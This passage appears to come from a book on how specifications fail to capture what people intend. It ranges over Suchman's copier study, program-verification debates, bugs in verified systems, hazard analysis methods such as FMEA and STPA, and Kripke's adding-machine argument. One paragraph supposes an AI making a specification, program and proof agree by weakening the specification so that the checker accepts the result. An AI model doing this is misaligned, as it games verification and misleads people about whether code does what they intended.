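About thirty years earlier, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist, had studied a different copier failure at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. She did the research for her doctoral dissertation, which she submitted at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1984. The copier had an expert help system, a program meant to work out what the user was trying to do and give suitable instructions.

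Suchman videotaped people using the help system for the first time. According to a summary of her study, *Plans and Situated Actions*, on the University of Cologne's website, the designers assumed that the user's purpose would give the machine enough context to interpret whatever the user did. The machine treated any action it could detect as evidence of the user's plan, then used that plan to interpret the next action.

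This works as long as the user follows the plan. Suppose the plan for copying a book is to open the cover, place a page on the glass, close the cover and press a button. The machine can detect only the cover and the button. A user reopens the cover because she thinks the first page was crooked. In the plan, an open cover means she is ready for the second page, so the machine displays the instruction for that page.

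The user might reasonably take this as a reply to what she had just done and conclude that the first page was fine, or she might think she had broken something. She could have explained the problem in a few words to a colleague standing next to her, who would probably have seen it from the way she was looking at the page, but the machine could detect only what she did with the cover and the button.

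In the terms used for the turnstile at the zoo, the machine shared too few events with its environment. Its specification was to display the instruction that matched the action it detected, and it could do this perfectly. The requirement was that the user get the help she needed. To expect a machine that met the specification to satisfy the requirement, the designers had to assume that the actions it could detect would show what the user was doing, which made those actions a proxy for her purpose.

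Suchman (1985) drew a broader conclusion in *Plans and Situated Actions*, which contrasts two views of how people act. In the first, which she attributes to cognitive scientists, a plan comes before an action and prescribes it at any level of detail, and people understand each other by recognising each other's plans. In the second, which she takes from social science, people act in response to their circumstances, and plans derive from this kind of action. If the second view is right, a help system that treats each action as a step in a plan misrepresents what its users are doing, even when it identifies the plan correctly.

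Suchman doesn't dispute that people make plans. Somebody who walks up to a copier with a book usually has a fairly good idea of what they want to do with it. In a later interview, quoted in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, she says that "plans are useful in all sorts of ways" and that people refer to them as they go along. But she argues that a plan isn't enough to complete the task, because people still have to work out how it applies to the situation in front of them.

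In the same interview she gives a more practical reason for the system's trouble: it had very limited access to what people were doing. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading. Suchman and*, calls the book that came out of the dissertation a landmark among principled challenges to the assumptions of cognitive science and "strong" AI. But a system that could detect so little would have confused its users whichever view of plans was right, so it is unclear how much the copier study can establish about human action in general. Either explanation counts against this particular design, but separating them would require giving a system much better information about its users and seeing whether it still went wrong when it tried to fit them to a plan.

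The help system and the scanner failed in similar ways. Each matched new input to the nearest item it had stored and used that item in its place. The scanner replaced a 6 with an 8 stored from the same page, and the help system handled an unexpected action as a step in a plan its designers had supplied. The user saw a clean digit or a clear instruction, with nothing to indicate that the match was poor.

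The two failures differed in what information the machine had. The scanner had a picture of the 6 and would have kept it if Xerox had stored the differences or stopped using pattern matching, so a software patch was enough. The help system never had the information it needed. Better software might have made it more cautious, for instance by having it ask the user what she was trying to do, but the system could not have detected a crooked page without a new sensor.

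Users were also more likely to notice the confusing instructions than the changed numbers. Suchman's users were standing at the machine when its instructions stopped making sense, while the scanner produced copies that looked good. By Kriesel's account, it had been changing numbers for eight years before anyone outside Xerox published the fault.

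## Can a mathematical proof show that a device will do what was intended?

An eight-year-old bug made Xerox's scanners change numbers at settings that the company had told customers were safe. Tests can easily miss such a bug, because nobody can try every possible page. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, so in principle it could have ruled the bug out. A proof could not have helped customers who chose the "normal" setting, because Xerox had designed that setting to allow substitutions.

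Program verification is the use of formal, mathematical techniques to debug software and its specifications (Boyer and Moore, *Program Verification*). Alan Turing proved a small program correct as early as 1948, according to *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989). To verify a program, the programmer writes the specification in a formal language and treats each instruction in the program as a mathematical operation. The proof shows that, for every input the specification covers, a machine that follows the instructions will produce an output the specification allows.

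It shows nothing beyond that, as a very small example makes clear:

- Specification: given any list of numbers, return a list in which no number is smaller than the one before it.
- Program: return an empty list.
- Proof: an empty list contains no numbers, so it contains none that is smaller than the one before it.

The proof is valid, but the program is useless because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Anyone who asks for a sorted list assumes that it will.

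Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) gives a similar example. A program has to split a number C into two factors, A and B, and its specification requires only that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. The programmer adds a condition that neither factor may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. For a prime number such as 7, the only whole numbers that satisfy the amended specification are −1 and −7, so the program has to give a silly answer.

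### The moon over Thule

A careful programmer would soon fix both of these specifications, but Smith's main example is harder to fix. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted it because the system was new, international tension was not particularly high, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The moon had risen, and the radar was picking up its own signals reflected off it. When staff first recognised the problem, they tried to override it but failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

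Smith wrote the paper for a physicians' symposium on unintentional nuclear war. The US Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on program verification and was planning a missile defence system that would need an estimated ten million lines of code. At the time, programmers could prove properties of programs up to several hundred lines long. Smith argued that people should not feel safer even if somebody proved all ten million lines correct.

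Smith's argument starts from the way designers describe the world to a computer. They build a model, which picks out some features and ignores the rest. A program that controls a patient's drugs might represent the patient by weight, age and sex, and leave out taste in music. Every model has to leave things out, because nobody could calculate with everything. But the computer's actions also affect what the model leaves out, since the drug goes into the whole patient. Smith mentions traffic lights that detect vehicles by their metal and so miss bicycles, and a tractor that was only halfway across a junction when the lights changed for the crossing traffic.

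The designers write both the specification and the program in the terms of the model, so a proof can show that the two agree, but not that the model fits the world. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this agreement "relative consistency" and to stop using the word "correctness", which he thought was somewhere between misleading and immoral. He added that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world. The branch of logic called model theory deals with how descriptions relate to models. Simulations don't show whether a model fits the world either, because programmers build them from the same kind of model.

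In Jackson's formula, E, S ⊢ R, most of what worried Smith belongs in E. The designers at Thule had in effect assumed that only missiles would return such an echo. If they had proved the program correct, the proof would have relied on the same assumption, and the alarm would still have gone off.

Smith uses the example of ordering a refrigerator to explain why the designers' problem went beyond forgetting the moon. Suppose a buyer orders one by contract from a supplier they don't trust. The contract can specify a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a volume and a price, but the buyer also expects that the refrigerator won't weigh more than a ton or fling projectiles across the kitchen when the door opens. The contract also shouldn't rule out good refrigerators. If a customer puts a working toaster inside one, the temperature will go out of range, and most people would blame the customer.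 Ordinary contracts work because people read them with common sense, which the programs of 1985 didn't have.

Smith thought proofs had some value. Trying to construct one forces programmers to make their model explicit, and they often find mistakes on the way. But he thought a proof could only supplement experience with a system in its real setting, and nobody could get that experience with a defence against nuclear attack.

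### What had anyone promised?

Six years earlier, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, had attacked program verification on different grounds. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians have read the proof, put it in their own words and used the result. In one of their stories, an American and a Japanese group published contradictory results about the same topological object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then produced a proof that agreed with the Americans, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider. De Millo and colleagues concluded that nobody should believe proofs about programs, because they are so long and dull that they will go unread.

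They also made two objections about specifications, which have held up better. The first is that what people want from a program is informal while the program itself is formal, so somebody has to translate one into the other without a proof that the translation is right. The second is that agreement between a program and its specification is good evidence only if people wrote the two independently. In practice, when a proof fails, programmers change whichever seems wrong until the two match.

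Leslie Lamport, in a note on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, credits the paper with some excellent observations. But he complains that it contrasted a sensible engineering approach that ignored verification with an unrealistic view of verification that only naive supporters held, though he admits there were quite a few of them. Forty years later, Lipton (2019) reports in *a polemical overreach* that a colleague of the editor of a planned collection of classic papers wanted the paper left out.

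The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988), arguing that we can prove things about an algorithm, which is an abstract structure, but not about a program running on a machine, which is a physical process. He reasoned that we learn how physical things behave only from experience, which never gives certainty, so a completely reliable method for guaranteeing what programs will do was "not even a theoretical possibility".

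In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, ten computer scientists including Nancy Leveson called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They said that Fetzer had cited nobody who claimed to offer an absolute guarantee, and that he had ignored many technical papers that carefully described the limits of proof. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two of the field's leading figures, had in effect made that claim.

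Both sides could find support. In 1969 Hoare had written that all the consequences of running a program "can, in principle, be found out from the text of the program itself". His sentence also contained the words "in any given environment", which critics tended to leave out. The logician Jon Barwise left them out in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), and a mathematician at MIT wrote in to correct him. But in 1978 John McCarthy, a pioneer of AI research, had written in *Expanding the Role of Verification in Computer Science Education* that it was a "continuing disgrace" that people still debugged programs when they could prove them correct. The ten were right about the careful literature, but some prominent people had promised much more than it did.

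Barwise's assessment of Fetzer's argument seems to me the fairest. He says the argument applies to all applied mathematics. A theorem about bridges or planets also holds only as far as the model fits. Engineers have unusually good models of computers because people designed computers and know how they work, so the gap between model and machine that bothered Fetzer is rather small. The gap between a computer's specification and its surroundings is much larger, because the surroundings include people. Barwise writes that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user's beliefs and wishes.

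### Purposes that a specification can capture

Ladkin, who analysed the A320's braking logic, accepts that a proof does not in general guarantee that a program does what people intend, and says nearly everybody in software engineering agrees. In *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), he objects to Smith's claim that a proof cannot guarantee this for any system.

His simplest counterexample is a specification that every device meets because it is true whatever happens, such as "the bell rings or it does not". If that is all anybody wants from the device, then any device that meets the specification does what was intended. In a 2019 message headed *Fetzer*, Ladkin uses the same example against Fetzer and says that the proof takes two lines. Nobody would pay for such a device, but one exception is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible.

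A more useful exception is a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, which for 12 and 18 is 6. Its purpose is mathematical, so a specification can state it exactly. The chip might still break, so Ladkin proves a weaker statement, that either the hardware has failed or the answer is right. If the answer is wrong, the owner knows that the hardware has failed.

Ladkin also disputes Smith's general view, using Bishop Berkeley's argument against John Locke. If people could know the world only through models, they could never tell what a model represented. They know that a model aeroplane represents an aeroplane because they can look at both. But if they can look at the aeroplane, they can sometimes describe it directly in the specification, without a model. A description can also leave things out without distorting what it describes. For example, "My jacket is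 red" omits the jacket's size and is still exactly true.

These points refute the claim that no system can be proved to do what people intend, but Smith's argument still applies to most devices. Ladkin concedes that perhaps nobody can show that the specification of a drug dispenser or a missile-warning system matches what people intend. A mathematical purpose does not guarantee a match either, as Smith's factoring program shows, but it lets the programmer compare the whole purpose with the whole specification without checking anything outside mathematics.

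Looking directly at the world would not have been enough at Thule either. The designers could have described the moon accurately if they had thought it relevant. But nobody can confirm by looking that only a missile returns a particular echo, because that claim covers everything that might ever come over the horizon.

### Bugs in verified programs

De Millo and colleagues wrongly predicted that for any real program, the message from an automatic checker "will never read 'VERIFIED'". By 2017 researchers had verified an operating system kernel, a compiler (which translates programs into machine instructions) and several distributed systems, in which servers keep copies of the same data so that the service keeps running if one crashes.

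Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three formally verified distributed systems and found 16 (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). They read the code, tested it with faulty network messages and disk errors, and checked whether bugs from one system also appeared in the others.

| System | Protocol | Connecting code | Specification | Verification tools |
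|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The protocol is the set of rules the servers use to coordinate their copies. Such rules are notoriously hard to implement, and Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs in the records of mature, unverified systems. They searched specifically for protocol bugs in the three verified systems and found none, so the proofs had worked as intended.

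Most of the bugs were in or around the connecting code, a few hundred lines that link the verified program to the network and the disk. Chapar used an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A lost message could permanently hide an update from a server's users, and a duplicate could overwrite a new value with an old one. Verdi saved a snapshot of its data after every thousand events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash between those two steps would destroy the data. In another Verdi bug, code generated from the verified program itself ran out of memory when a server had to catch up on more than 500,000 missed requests, because the proof did not cover memory use.

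The connecting code is part of the verified program's environment, so these were false assumptions about the environment. A customer who bought the whole server would more naturally call most of them programming errors, but the proof did not protect against them under either description.

IronFleet's specification bug resembles the empty list. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and a server asked to add money to an account must do so only once. IronFleet did discard duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider discarding duplicates part of the guarantee they had proved. They added a comment to the code saying so.

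The bug in Chapar's specification was in an example about sharing photos. The check should have confirmed that anyone who could see the announcement of a new photo could also see the photo. Instead, it confirmed that the announcement was not blank immediately after the program had read it, so the check could never fail. Two of the three bugs in the tools were more worrying, because they could make the checker accept an incorrect program.

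Three research prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and the team concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications, so it may have missed problems elsewhere. However, the record of the verified compiler CompCert suggests the same conclusion. By the mid-2010s, researchers had found thousands of bugs in ordinary compilers by testing them, but they had found no test that made the verified parts of CompCert produce wrong code.

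### When machines write the proofs

Verification used to take so much skilled labour that few programmers attempted it. AI systems can now write programs and proofs, and Martin Kleppmann predicted in the title of a December 2025 post that AI "will make formal verification go mainstream". *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026), Aktagon Signals' machine-written summary of a post that revisits the objections of 1979, gives as one reason that people understand less of the code when AI agents write it, so they need another basis for trusting it.

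This weakens the complaint that nobody reads the proofs, because a program can check every step equally thoroughly. In another message in the 2019 discussion, Ladkin agrees with De Millo and colleagues that formal proofs about programs are impenetrable, but he doesn't think it matters much. Somebody still has to read the specification. The disagreement over IronFleet's duplicates suggests that specifications would benefit from the arguing and rephrasing that De Millo and colleagues admired in mathematics.

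The specification may become the main remaining source of error if people verify enough of everything else. In the 2017 study, it accounted for only two of the 16 bugs. But IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three systems, had four bugs, all in the specification or the tools and none in the connecting code. Fonseca and colleagues thought that verifying the communication code would have prevented about half of the bugs in the connecting code. If AI makes verification easy, more systems should resemble IronFleet, and a larger share of their remaining faults will lie in what people asked for and what they assumed about the world.

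One programmer replied to Kleppmann's post that most everyday problems were already confusing screens, customers who are not clear about what they want, and people who use software in unexpected ways.

Machine-written proofs also make the old objection about independence more serious. If the same AI writes the specification, the program and the proof, it can make all three agree by weakening the specification, or it can repeat the same misunderstanding in all three. The checker will accept the result either way, so a person who reads only that the program was "verified" learns little about whether it does what was intended.

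Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that can find some omissions in a specification. It disables pieces of a program and runs the verification again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification has probably left something out. Applied to a working sorting program with the faulty specification above, the tool could reveal that the specification allows the program to throw numbers away. But it can only find omissions that concern something the programmers built. The designers at Thule had not thought of the moon, so their program would have had no moon-related piece to disable.

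## How do engineers look for requirements that nobody wrote down?

A delivery robot standing still at a pedestrian crossing blocked a person in a wheelchair from getting off the crossing. Yoav Hollander, who has worked on testing methods for chips and automated vehicles, mentions the case in Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026). Most designers would consider it safe for a robot to stop, and nobody had written down that "even a bot doing nothing can be unsafe".

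Hollander says such omissions are obvious once somebody has discovered them and impossible to list beforehand. A proof would not have caught them, for the same reason it would not have caught the omission of the moon at Thule. But engineers can look for omissions before an accident, using several methods that prompt them to ask questions they might not otherwise have asked.

### Asking how each part might break

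One of the oldest methods is failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA. Analysts list the parts of a system, ask how each might fail to do its job, and work out the causes of each failure and its effect on the whole system. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) traces FMEA to a 1949 procedure for weapons systems. NASA used it on Apollo, and by the 1970s it had spread to airliners, cars and offshore oil.

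Many versions also score each failure, so that engineers know which to deal with first. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, rated severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiplied the three. An invented analysis of the delivery robot might include these rows:

| Part | How it might fail | Effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
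| Drive motor | Stops | Robot stands still and delivers late | 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Camera | Goes dark | Robot stops and waits for help | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Brake | Does not hold | Robot rolls into somebody | 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 |

The engineers would improve the brake. The table doesn't include the robot at the crossing, because its motor, camera and brake were presumably all working. The closest rows are the two in which the robot stands still, and they have the lowest scores because the analysts assumed that a stationary robot hurts nobody. A thoughtful analyst might find the problem by asking where the robot would be standing when its motor stopped, but FMEA doesn't prompt that question.

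The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a similar failure on the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off, as cars do on a ferry. No part of any car had failed, but the device disabled the rental cars, nobody could drive them off, and the ferries were at a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

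Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that FMEA is only for finding defects in components and belongs inside a wider assessment of the whole system. It is a sensible way to decide, for example, which valve needs a spare.

Fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in 1961 for the Minuteman missile, starts with an accident and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it, whereas FMEA takes failures one at a time. But the tree includes only what the analysts have thought of. In an example from Thomas, the tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system left out the possibility that the air traffic controller would not see a warning on the screen.

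### Asking which commands could do harm

Engineers using Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also start with the harm, but they then look for ways people and machines might give the wrong commands, whether or not anything has broken. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions and missing design requirements among the causes STPA can help anticipate.

The example below applies the handbook's steps to a pump that hospitals use for pain relief. The pump pushes an opioid into the patient's vein at a slow, steady rate, and the patient can press a button for an extra dose. Too many extra doses can be dangerous. The analysis is invented, and a real one would be much longer.

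The analysts begin with losses, which are whatever the people involved most want to avoid. Here the patient might come to harm from the drug, or might be left in pain. Next come the hazards that could lead to these losses:

- H1: the patient receives more opioid than is safe.
- H2: the patient receives too little opioid to relieve the pain.

The handbook warns against writing hazards such as "the motor fails", because analysts who name a part this early tend to overlook other causes. Negating a hazard gives a first, very general requirement. For example, "the patient receives more opioid than is safe" becomes "the patient must not receive more opioid than is safe".

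The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. Commands go down the page and feedback goes up.

```
                  Nurse
   settings,        |  ^    display,
   start and stop   v  |    alarms
             Pump controller  <----  Patient's button
   run and stop     |  ^    motor movement,
                    v  |    pressure in the line
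            Motor and drug line
                    |
                    v       opioid
                 Patient
```

The drawing alone can reveal a gap. This pump controls whether the patient gets a powerful drug, but its only information about the patient comes from the button. A nurse can see that a patient is drowsy, but only while in the room.

In the third step, the analysts take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. STPA gives them four ways to consider. For the command "give an extra dose", they might write:

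| How the command can be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The pump refuses a dose to a patient in pain who could safely have one | H2 |
| The controller gives it | The pump gives a dose to a patient who is already heavily sedated | H1 |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The pump gives a second dose before the first has taken full effect | H1 |
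| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The pump keeps running after it has delivered the full dose | H1 |

Each entry has to include a context, such as "already heavily sedated", because the pump is meant to give extra doses. Restating the second row as a prohibition produces a requirement that may not have been in anyone's notes: the pump must not give an extra dose to a heavily sedated patient. A programmer could not implement this because the pump can't detect sedation, so the engineers have to add a sensor or write down an assumption that makes one unnecessary.

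The last step is to work out how each unsafe command could come about. The pump might give a dose to a heavily sedated patient for several reasons:

- The button sticks, and the pump registers presses that nobody made.
- The program checks only how long ago the last extra dose was, and ignores the drug that has been flowing in steadily.
- A relative presses the button while the patient is asleep, hoping to spare them pain.

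FMEA would also find the sticking button. When a helpful relative presses the button, every part works. The designers used a button press as a proxy for the patient being awake and in pain, but it is a poor proxy when someone else does the pressing.

The analysts also look for ways a correct command could produce the wrong result. If the drug in the pump is twice the concentration the nurse entered, the pump will deliver the right volume but twice the intended dose.

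STPA treats people as controllers too, so the analysts repeat the exercise for the nurse. On a typical pump, the nurse selects a setting, edits it and then submits the new value, according to *A preliminary hazard analysis for the GIP number entry software*, a study of infusion pumps. Suppose a nurse enters half the current rate for a drowsy patient but is called away before submitting it. If the screen still displays the new number, the next person to look will think the pump is running at the lower rate. The missing requirement might be that the pump sounds a reminder when someone has edited a value but not submitted it.

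If the analysts had applied the second row of the table to the delivery robot, they would have had to ask when stopping could be dangerous. That is a much better prompt than anything in FMEA, but somebody would still have had to think of a wheelchair to answer it.

The handbook's worked example is an aircraft's automatic brakes, and its list of reasons why the brakes might not come on includes a wet runway and a crosswind landing, both of which contributed to the Warsaw overrun. This doesn't show that STPA would have found them in advance, because the handbook appeared 25 years after the accident and describes it in its introduction.

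### Does STPA find more?

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Sulaman and colleagues summarise a study of a new procedure for airliners changing altitude over the ocean. STPA produced 19 safety requirements that were missing from both official analyses.

One objection is that the people who compared STPA with methods such as FMEA had introduced STPA or helped to develop it. People who believe in a method usually know it well and may try harder with it. In the airliner study, the official analysis was also several years old by the time anyone applied STPA, and people often find something new when they look at a problem a second time.

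Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students at the University of Stuttgart try three safety analysis methods on the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time, with two hours of training beforehand and two hours for the task.

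| Method | Share of safety requirements found | Share of types of requirement found | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 30% | 88 |

STPA found the largest share of the requirements but took the longest, so the handbook's claim about how long it takes does not seem to hold for beginners. The share it found was about 36 percent larger than FMEA's, but only about 10 percent larger per minute of work.

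The shares in the first column add up to exactly 100 percent, so either no two methods found the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the study counted shared requirements more than once. The figures therefore show that STPA led to longer lists, but not how many of its requirements the other methods missed. Each group handed in one joint list per task, so there were only three lists for each method. The types of requirement came partly from a classification in Leveson's own book, which may have favoured STPA, and Abdulkhaleq wrote a doctoral thesis that builds on the method.

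Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One of them had already applied STPA to the system, and *Hazard Analysis Using STPA* reports that the first step alone identified 14 inadequate commands or events. A colleague then carried out an FMEA from the same documents without looking at the STPA results. The two analyses took about the same time, and the team concluded that they gave similar results.

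One reason may be that this FMEA was unusually broad. Its possible causes included an erroneous specification, and one row covered an attacker posing as a measuring device. An experienced analyst can evidently apply FMEA to much more than broken parts. But the comparison used only one system and one analyst for each method, so the results may reflect the analysts as much as the methods.

*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favors STPA over functional hazard analysis, another older method. STPA looks like a good choice for systems in which software and people give the commands, because it prompts engineers to ask useful questions that FMEA in its usual form does not. The claim that STPA wins every comparison was already too strong when the handbook came out in 2018, since Sulaman and colleagues had published their comparison online in December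 2017.

STPA also misses problems. In *A Hazard Analysis Method for Systematic Identification of Safety Requirements*, Masci, Zhang and colleagues re-examined an experimental radiotherapy machine called Gantry-2, which another team had already analysed with standard STPA. They used the same documents but added 16 prompts about user interfaces, such as whether the operator can undo an action. For one unsafe command, starting the treatment with no patient, they found seven problems that the first team had not reported. In one, the machine is slow to react to the start button, so the operator presses it again, and the machine counts every press as another treatment.

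The second team had the first team's results to compare with, so the new prompts may not be the only reason it found more, but the first list was clearly incomplete. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that an extended version of STPA for machine learning also found hazards that the standard version missed, but was more complicated and took longer.

### Searching through situations

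FMEA and STPA both start from a description of the system. Companies that build automated vehicles also search through the situations a vehicle might meet.

The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles: Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle is faulty. (A companion standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults in the electronics.) The cause may be a gap in the specification, a sensor that isn't good enough for the conditions, or a driver who misuses the system in a way that its makers could have foreseen. The standard sorts situations into four groups, with examples here for automatic emergency braking:

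| | Vehicle behaves safely | Vehicle behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know about the situation | A stationary car ahead in daylight | Low sun blinds the camera |
| Engineers do not know about it | An odd-looking trailer that happens to cause no trouble | Something nobody has yet thought of or met |

Engineers try to shrink both groups on the right. They can deal with a known danger such as low sun by adding a radar, for example. To shrink the bottom right-hand group, they first have to find the dangerous situations in it through analysis, simulation and a great deal of driving. Each one they find moves up a row, where they can address it. The standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, because nobody could show that the bottom right-hand group is empty.

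Engineers can organise the search with coverage-driven verification. They list the conditions that might matter and the values each can take. A computer then generates tests from different combinations, checks how the system behaves in each, and records which combinations it has tried. Hollander, who helped invent the method, says it became the standard way to check chip designs and that developers of automated vehicles use it heavily.

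For the delivery robot, the list might contain four kinds of weather, three levels of light, five kinds of crossing, six kinds of passer-by and four things the robot could be doing. That makes 1,440 combinations, more than anyone would want to write tests for by hand, but a simulator could run them all. Five more conditions with four values each would bring the total to about 1.5 million, and the engineers might have to test only a sample. From the record of tests run, they could then see, for instance, that no test had yet put a wheelchair user in front of a waiting robot.

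Engineers can test a robot in a simulator that combines items from a list of conditions. This can produce combinations nobody had imagined, but it will include wheelchair users only if somebody put them on the list. The simulator also needs a check that can detect the failure. If the only check is that the robot never hits anyone, a robot that stays still will always pass.

Instead of searching through every situation a device might meet, engineers can limit the situations by writing an operational design domain, a statement of the conditions in which they designed the device to work. Khlaaf's example is an automated car that is safe on a highway in clear weather but may not be safe on city streets or in bad weather. In Jackson's terms, the makers are writing down part of E where their customers can read it.

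Such a statement might have helped in some of the earlier cases. If the Patriot battery had come with a limit on how long it could run without a restart, its crew at Dhahran would have had a reason to restart it. But the domain covers only the conditions that engineers think to mention. The delivery robot's makers might have ruled out snow and steep hills and allowed pedestrian crossings without considering who else uses a crossing.

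### When is the list complete?

None of these methods can prove that engineers have found every requirement. Leveson and Thomas come closest to claiming this in the handbook, where they describe STPA's four kinds of unsafe command as "provably complete". That is plausible, since a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and an otherwise safe command can still come at the wrong time or last for the wrong length of time. But the claim doesn't extend to the contexts in which a command is unsafe, which the analysts have to supply. *FSTPA-I*, a mathematical version of this part of STPA, automates much of the work, but the engineer must still specify the system's variables and their possible values. If nobody includes a variable for how sedated the patient is, a computer can check every combination and still miss the dangerous one.

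The developers of STPA are still working on the problem. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to write causal scenarios, partly so that people can check them for gaps.

Engineers often stop looking when they stop finding anything. Hollander warns that when the rate of discovery levels off, the remaining risk may be acceptable, or the search may be stuck. Two teams working separately can get a rough idea of which is true. Suppose one team finds 20 problems and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team has found half of the first team's problems, so it has probably found about half of all the problems, which suggests a total of about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. But this estimate assumes that all the problems are about equally easy to find, and it leaves out any that neither team would ever have thought of.

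## Can a device that follows its design malfunction, and whose intention decides?

Two teams can compare the problems they have found in a device only if they agree on how it should have behaved. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that nothing in the device's physical behaviour can determine what it should have done.

Kripke made the point in a long footnote to his book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) and expanded it in lectures two years later. Burgess's *Kripke on Functionalism* (2016) sets out the argument from a transcript of one of those lectures. Kripke was attacking functionalism, a theory of mind that compares mental states to the states of a computer running a program, but his argument begins with ordinary machines.

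Imagine an adding machine that has never received a number as large as 57. Somebody enters 68 + 57, and it displays 5. Most people would say it was broken, but 5 is correct if the builder wanted the machine to compute "quus", an operation Kripke invented that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. A machine built to compute quus would be malfunctioning if it displayed 125. Every earlier answer the machine gave fits both addition and quus.

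Whether a machine with a broken part is malfunctioning also depends on what it was meant to do. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, points out that a machine with a stuck gear could be doing exactly what it should if its program were eccentric enough. We can't settle the matter by saying that the machine would have displayed 125 if it had not malfunctioned, because that assumes it was supposed to be adding.

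Several of Feser's readers objected that anyone could open the machine and look at its circuits. That would show what the machine will do with 68 and 57, but not whether the result is a mistake. One reader's example was a pocket calculator that displays "Error" when a sum goes above 10⁹⁹. It might be failing to add, or it might be correctly carrying out an operation that stops at that point. Similarly, burning out would be a malfunction in most circuits, but a fuse is designed to do it.

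Burgess explains that malfunctioning is a relation between a machine and a program, though it looks like a simple physical property such as being hot. Once somebody names the program, whether the machine departs from it is a factual question. People rarely notice that malfunction depends on a program, because most machines have designers who supply one. *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* treats this dependence as a threat to the definition of a computer. The difficulty is smaller for machines that people have built, since anyone can ask the builders or read the specification, but the builders may disagree or may have specified something they did not want.

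Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, adds that a description becomes a specification only when somebody gives it authority over a program. Suppose a note beside a program reads "returns the greatest common divisor", and the program returns something else. If the note is a specification, the programmer should correct the program, but if it is a stranger's guess about what the program does, the stranger should correct the note. The note's wording is the same in both cases, so we can tell whether it is a specification by seeing whether people change the program or the note when the two don't match.

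### Dysfunction and misfunction

If the standard comes from the design, it might seem that a device which follows its design can't malfunction. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, defend a version of this claim for software. They distinguish two kinds of malfunction:

- Dysfunction: an item does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect of items of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth will usually start the engine, but not always.
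- Misfunction: an item does its job but has a side effect that gives people a reason not to use it, and that comparable items do not have. Some Olympus cameras took good pictures but overheated and could burn the user.

A whole model can misfunction. One model of gas oven cooked perfectly well but scorched the floor because it lacked an adequate heat shield. Dysfunction, on this definition, affects only individual items, because we judge it by comparing an item with the rest of its type. If a model of ballpoint pen hardly writes, the model is badly designed, but each pen works as well as one can expect of that model.

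To count as a misfunction, the side effect also has to be avoidable. Ordinary petrol cars pollute, but Floridi and colleagues do not call this a misfunction, because burning fuel unavoidably produces exhaust. They accept that this judgement could change once clean cars become widely available at a similar cost.

Their argument about software can be reconstructed in six steps:

1. An item dysfunctions only if it works less reliably or less well than people can expect of its type.
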